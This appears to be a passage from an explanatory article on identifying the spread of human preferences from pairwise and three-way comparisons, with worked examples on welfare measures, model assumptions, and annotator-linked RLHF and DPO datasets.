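### One graded answer instead of two

The organiser can instead ask each person just once whether they *strongly* prefer one answer to the other. In the model, people say yes if they value the first answer more than the second by at least a threshold τ between 0 and 1. Voters with opposite preferences no longer cancel out, because someone with a mild preference says no whichever answer is named first.

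When τ = 0.9, only voters within 26 degrees of the question's direction say yes. In the even population, any given question gets a yes from 14% of voters. In the population with two camps, half say yes to a question that points towards either camp, and nobody says yes to one at right angles to both.

Ge and colleagues proved that one graded answer per person identifies the whole distribution for almost every threshold. The exceptions include ordinary values such as τ = 0.5 when there are two features. At that threshold, people say yes if they are within 60 degrees of the question. If the population consists of three equal camps 120 degrees apart, exactly one camp is always in range, so a third of the population says yes to every question. The same would happen if voters were spread evenly, so the answers can't distinguish the two populations. Every threshold between 0 and 1 still identifies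 the distribution's first two moments.

Graded questions also require more control than ordinary comparisons, because the response depends on the size of the difference between two answers as well as its direction. The organiser has to hold that size fixed, and people must mean the same thing by "strongly". Ge and colleagues give no sample size for this method, because the estimates become very unstable when the threshold is close to an exception.

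### What the moments are good for

With the second moment, an organiser can take inequality into account. Risk-adjusted welfare is an answer's average value minus α times the standard deviation of its value, where α sets how much inequality matters. Single comparisons couldn't separate a population split 60% to 40% between opposite camps from one with 20% in a camp and 80% spread evenly. An answer of length 1 that points towards the 60% camp in the first population, or the 20% camp in the second, has an average value of 0.2 in both. Its standard deviation is 0.98 in the first and 0.75 in the second, so with α = 0.25 it scores −0.04 in the first and 0.01 in the second. A neutral answer that everyone values at 0 is therefore better than this answer only in the first population.

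The measure has a serious flaw, though, because it can score an answer below one that everyone likes less. Suppose one person in ten values an answer at 1 and the rest value it at 0.1. Its average is 0.19 and its standard deviation is 0.27, so with α = 1 it scores −0.08 and loses to an answer that everyone values at 0. Similar examples exist for every positive α.

Nash welfare, the average logarithm of people's values, avoids this, since an answer that everyone prefers always scores higher. Moments determine the average of any polynomial, and a polynomial can approximate the logarithm, so moments can approximate Nash welfare. If the highest value anyone gives an answer is at most nine times the lowest, two moments give the answer's Nash welfare to within 0.17 and four give it to within 0.025. But Nash welfare requires all values to be positive, and an answer can't have a positive value for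 both a voter and that voter's opposite. It therefore can't be used in the populations with opposite camps without some change to the model.

An organiser may also want a set of answers that represents different views. Ge and colleagues score a set by averaging the value each person gives to their favourite answer in it. If there are two equal camps and room for two answers, choosing one answer for each camp gives everyone a value of 1, while choosing two for the same camp gives an average of 0. In general, their method needs about 2Bd/ε moments to get within ε of the best set, where B is the highest value anyone gives an answer. With ten features (d = 10), B = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is 200 moments (ignoring a constant), which is too many to estimate.

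Estimating the second moment is practical, because the number of people needed grows roughly in proportion to d, as it does for the average voter. The guarantee for risk-adjusted welfare is weaker. Taking a square root to get the standard deviation magnifies small errors, so halving the guaranteed error can take sixteen times as many people. The bounds for higher moments are much larger if each person makes only two comparisons. For the fourth moment with ten features, the bound on the number of people contains a factor of 11¹⁴, or about 380 trillion, compared with 100 when each person makes four comparisons. These are upper limits, and a better method might need far fewer people, but for now the theorem about the whole distribution mainly shows what is possible in principle.

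### Do the assumptions hold?

The model's results depend most on everyone's vector having the same length. Suppose half the voters have weights (1, 0), the other half have (0, 1), and the organiser must choose between answers with features (1, 0) and (0, 1.2). The answers' average values are 0.5 and 0.6, so the second answer is better. If the first group cares three times as much, with weights (3, 0), the averages become 1.5 and 0.6 and the first answer is better, even though nobody's preferences between any two answers have changed. One could still defend equal lengths as a way of giving everyone an equal say.

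*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that anonymous comparisons can't reveal which answer has the highest average value. This is compatible with Ge and colleagues' result because Shirali and colleagues let each type of person assign any value to each answer, with no features or common length to connect one comparison to another.

The linear form is also restrictive. A model with length as a feature can't represent a person who prefers medium-length answers, because a weighted sum can only favour longer answers or shorter ones. Adding squared length as another feature solves this but makes it harder to ask questions in every direction, because no answer can be longer than another and have a smaller squared length. Richer features make the linear assumption more believable, but they weaken the assumption that questions can be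 asked in every direction.

Even simple directions may be missing from real data if language models write all the answers. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found wide variation in the values they preferred in chatbot answers. But when a model wrote four answers to an everyday prompt independently of one another, on average only 15% of the sets included an answer that expressed traditional values, and 30% included one that put economic and physical security first. Asking the model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60% and 53%. As with recommender systems, weighting can't make up for comparisons that are missing from the data.

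Random mistakes don't affect what the organiser can identify, but they greatly increase the number of people needed. If people choose by the Bradley–Terry formula between answers whose features differ by a vector of length 1, estimating the average voter with ten features takes about 170,000 people instead of 6,000. Fewer people are needed if the answers differ more.

The method also needs the errors in each person's two answers to be independent. If a passing mood affects both answers, the link between them will look like a lasting difference in values. There is some evidence that ratings are unstable in PRISM, a dataset in which people rated answers from 21 language models on a scale from 1 to 100. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) identified 44 cases in which the same person rated the same answer to the same prompt at least 15 points apart, and sometimes up to 90. The search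 looked only for gaps of at least 15 points, so it doesn't show how common they are, but they are a reason not to rely on a single rating per person.

### Asking for the best of three

When a person picks A from A, B and C, that one choice gives two linked comparisons, A over B and A over C. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, use an older result from econometrics to show that one such choice per person can identify the distribution of weights. Their result doesn't require vectors of equal length, but it does require that each person's random choices follow the Plackett–Luce model exactly and that the answers vary enough in their features.

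Suppose half the population values three answers at 2, 0 and −2, and the other half values them at −2, 0 and 2. In a second population, everyone values all three at 0. Under the Bradley–Terry model, every pair splits 50–50 in both populations. But when people choose among all three, about 12% of the first population picks the middle answer, compared with a third of the second.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested this on simulated users with three personality types, two of which were exact opposites. Each user made one choice, between two options or among three, and an algorithm sorted the users into types and trained a language model for each type. For both opposite types, the best of these models predicted preferences with 58% accuracy when users had three options, compared with 52% and 55% when they had two. For the third type, accuracy was slightly lower with three options, at 63% compared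 with 65%. Models trained on plentiful data and given the users' true types reached 71% to 77%, so the third option helped with the opposite types, but most of the gap remained.

In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion without using features. They assume that people's values for the candidates follow a joint normal distribution, and ask whether people who like one candidate also tend to like another. Pairwise comparisons can't determine these correlations, but rankings of three can. The number of rankings needed grows roughly like m², and no method can do much better, because every pair of candidates has to appear often enough. Collecting that many rankings is manageable when the candidates are items on a menu, but not when they are all the responses a chatbot could give. In that case, Ge and colleagues' dependence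 on d is a great advantage.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues used survey data to choose a menu of two kinds of sushi. A model without correlations chose fatty tuna and tuna, which appeal to many of the same people. The model trained on choices among three options chose sea urchin and tuna instead, and more people found their favourite on that menu. It was only slightly better at predicting individual choices among the same ten kinds of sushi, with 68% accuracy against 66%. Knowing which kinds appeal to the same people seems to be more useful for choosing a varied set than for predicting the next answer.

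### Keeping a record of who answered

Shirali and colleagues used pairs of answers from the same person to correct direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Suppose A and B are each chosen half the time. If everyone is indifferent, the same person will pick A twice in a row 25% of the time. If half the people strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer B, the figure is nearly 50%. The amount by which the observed rate exceeds 25% gives an estimate of how much people's preferences vary, which standard DPO doesn't account for. In a small simulation with three types of user, DPO favoured a compromise between them, while the corrected version favoured the options with the highest average value. The correction is only approximate.

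An exact method is possible if one person of each type judges every pair. Suppose one type picks A over B 90% of the time and another does so 20% of the time. Both pick A 18% of the time and both pick B 8% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, the logarithm of 18/8 equals the sum of the two types' differences in reward between A and B. This sum is positive, so A has the higher average reward. But this method discards every case in which the types disagree. Shirali and colleagues proved that with more than three types, any exact method that trains the language model directly in this way must do the same.

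Developers can use such methods only if their data shows which comparisons came from the same person. According to *MixDPO* (2026), Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons came from about 115 annotators but doesn't show who made which comparison. Some of those people must have answered many times, but nobody outside the company can now link their answers. PRISM identifies its annotators by number, with at most 50 records each, as *Drift* (2025) notes. Fifty comparisons from one person form 1,225 linked pairs. These pairs overlap, so they are less informative than pairs from 1,225 different people, but they require no extra data collection.

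A long series of answers about politics or religion can make a person recognisable even without a name. To protect privacy, a developer could split each person's record into separate pairs of answers before publishing it. Under Ge and colleagues' assumptions, these pairs are enough to identify the distribution of voters.
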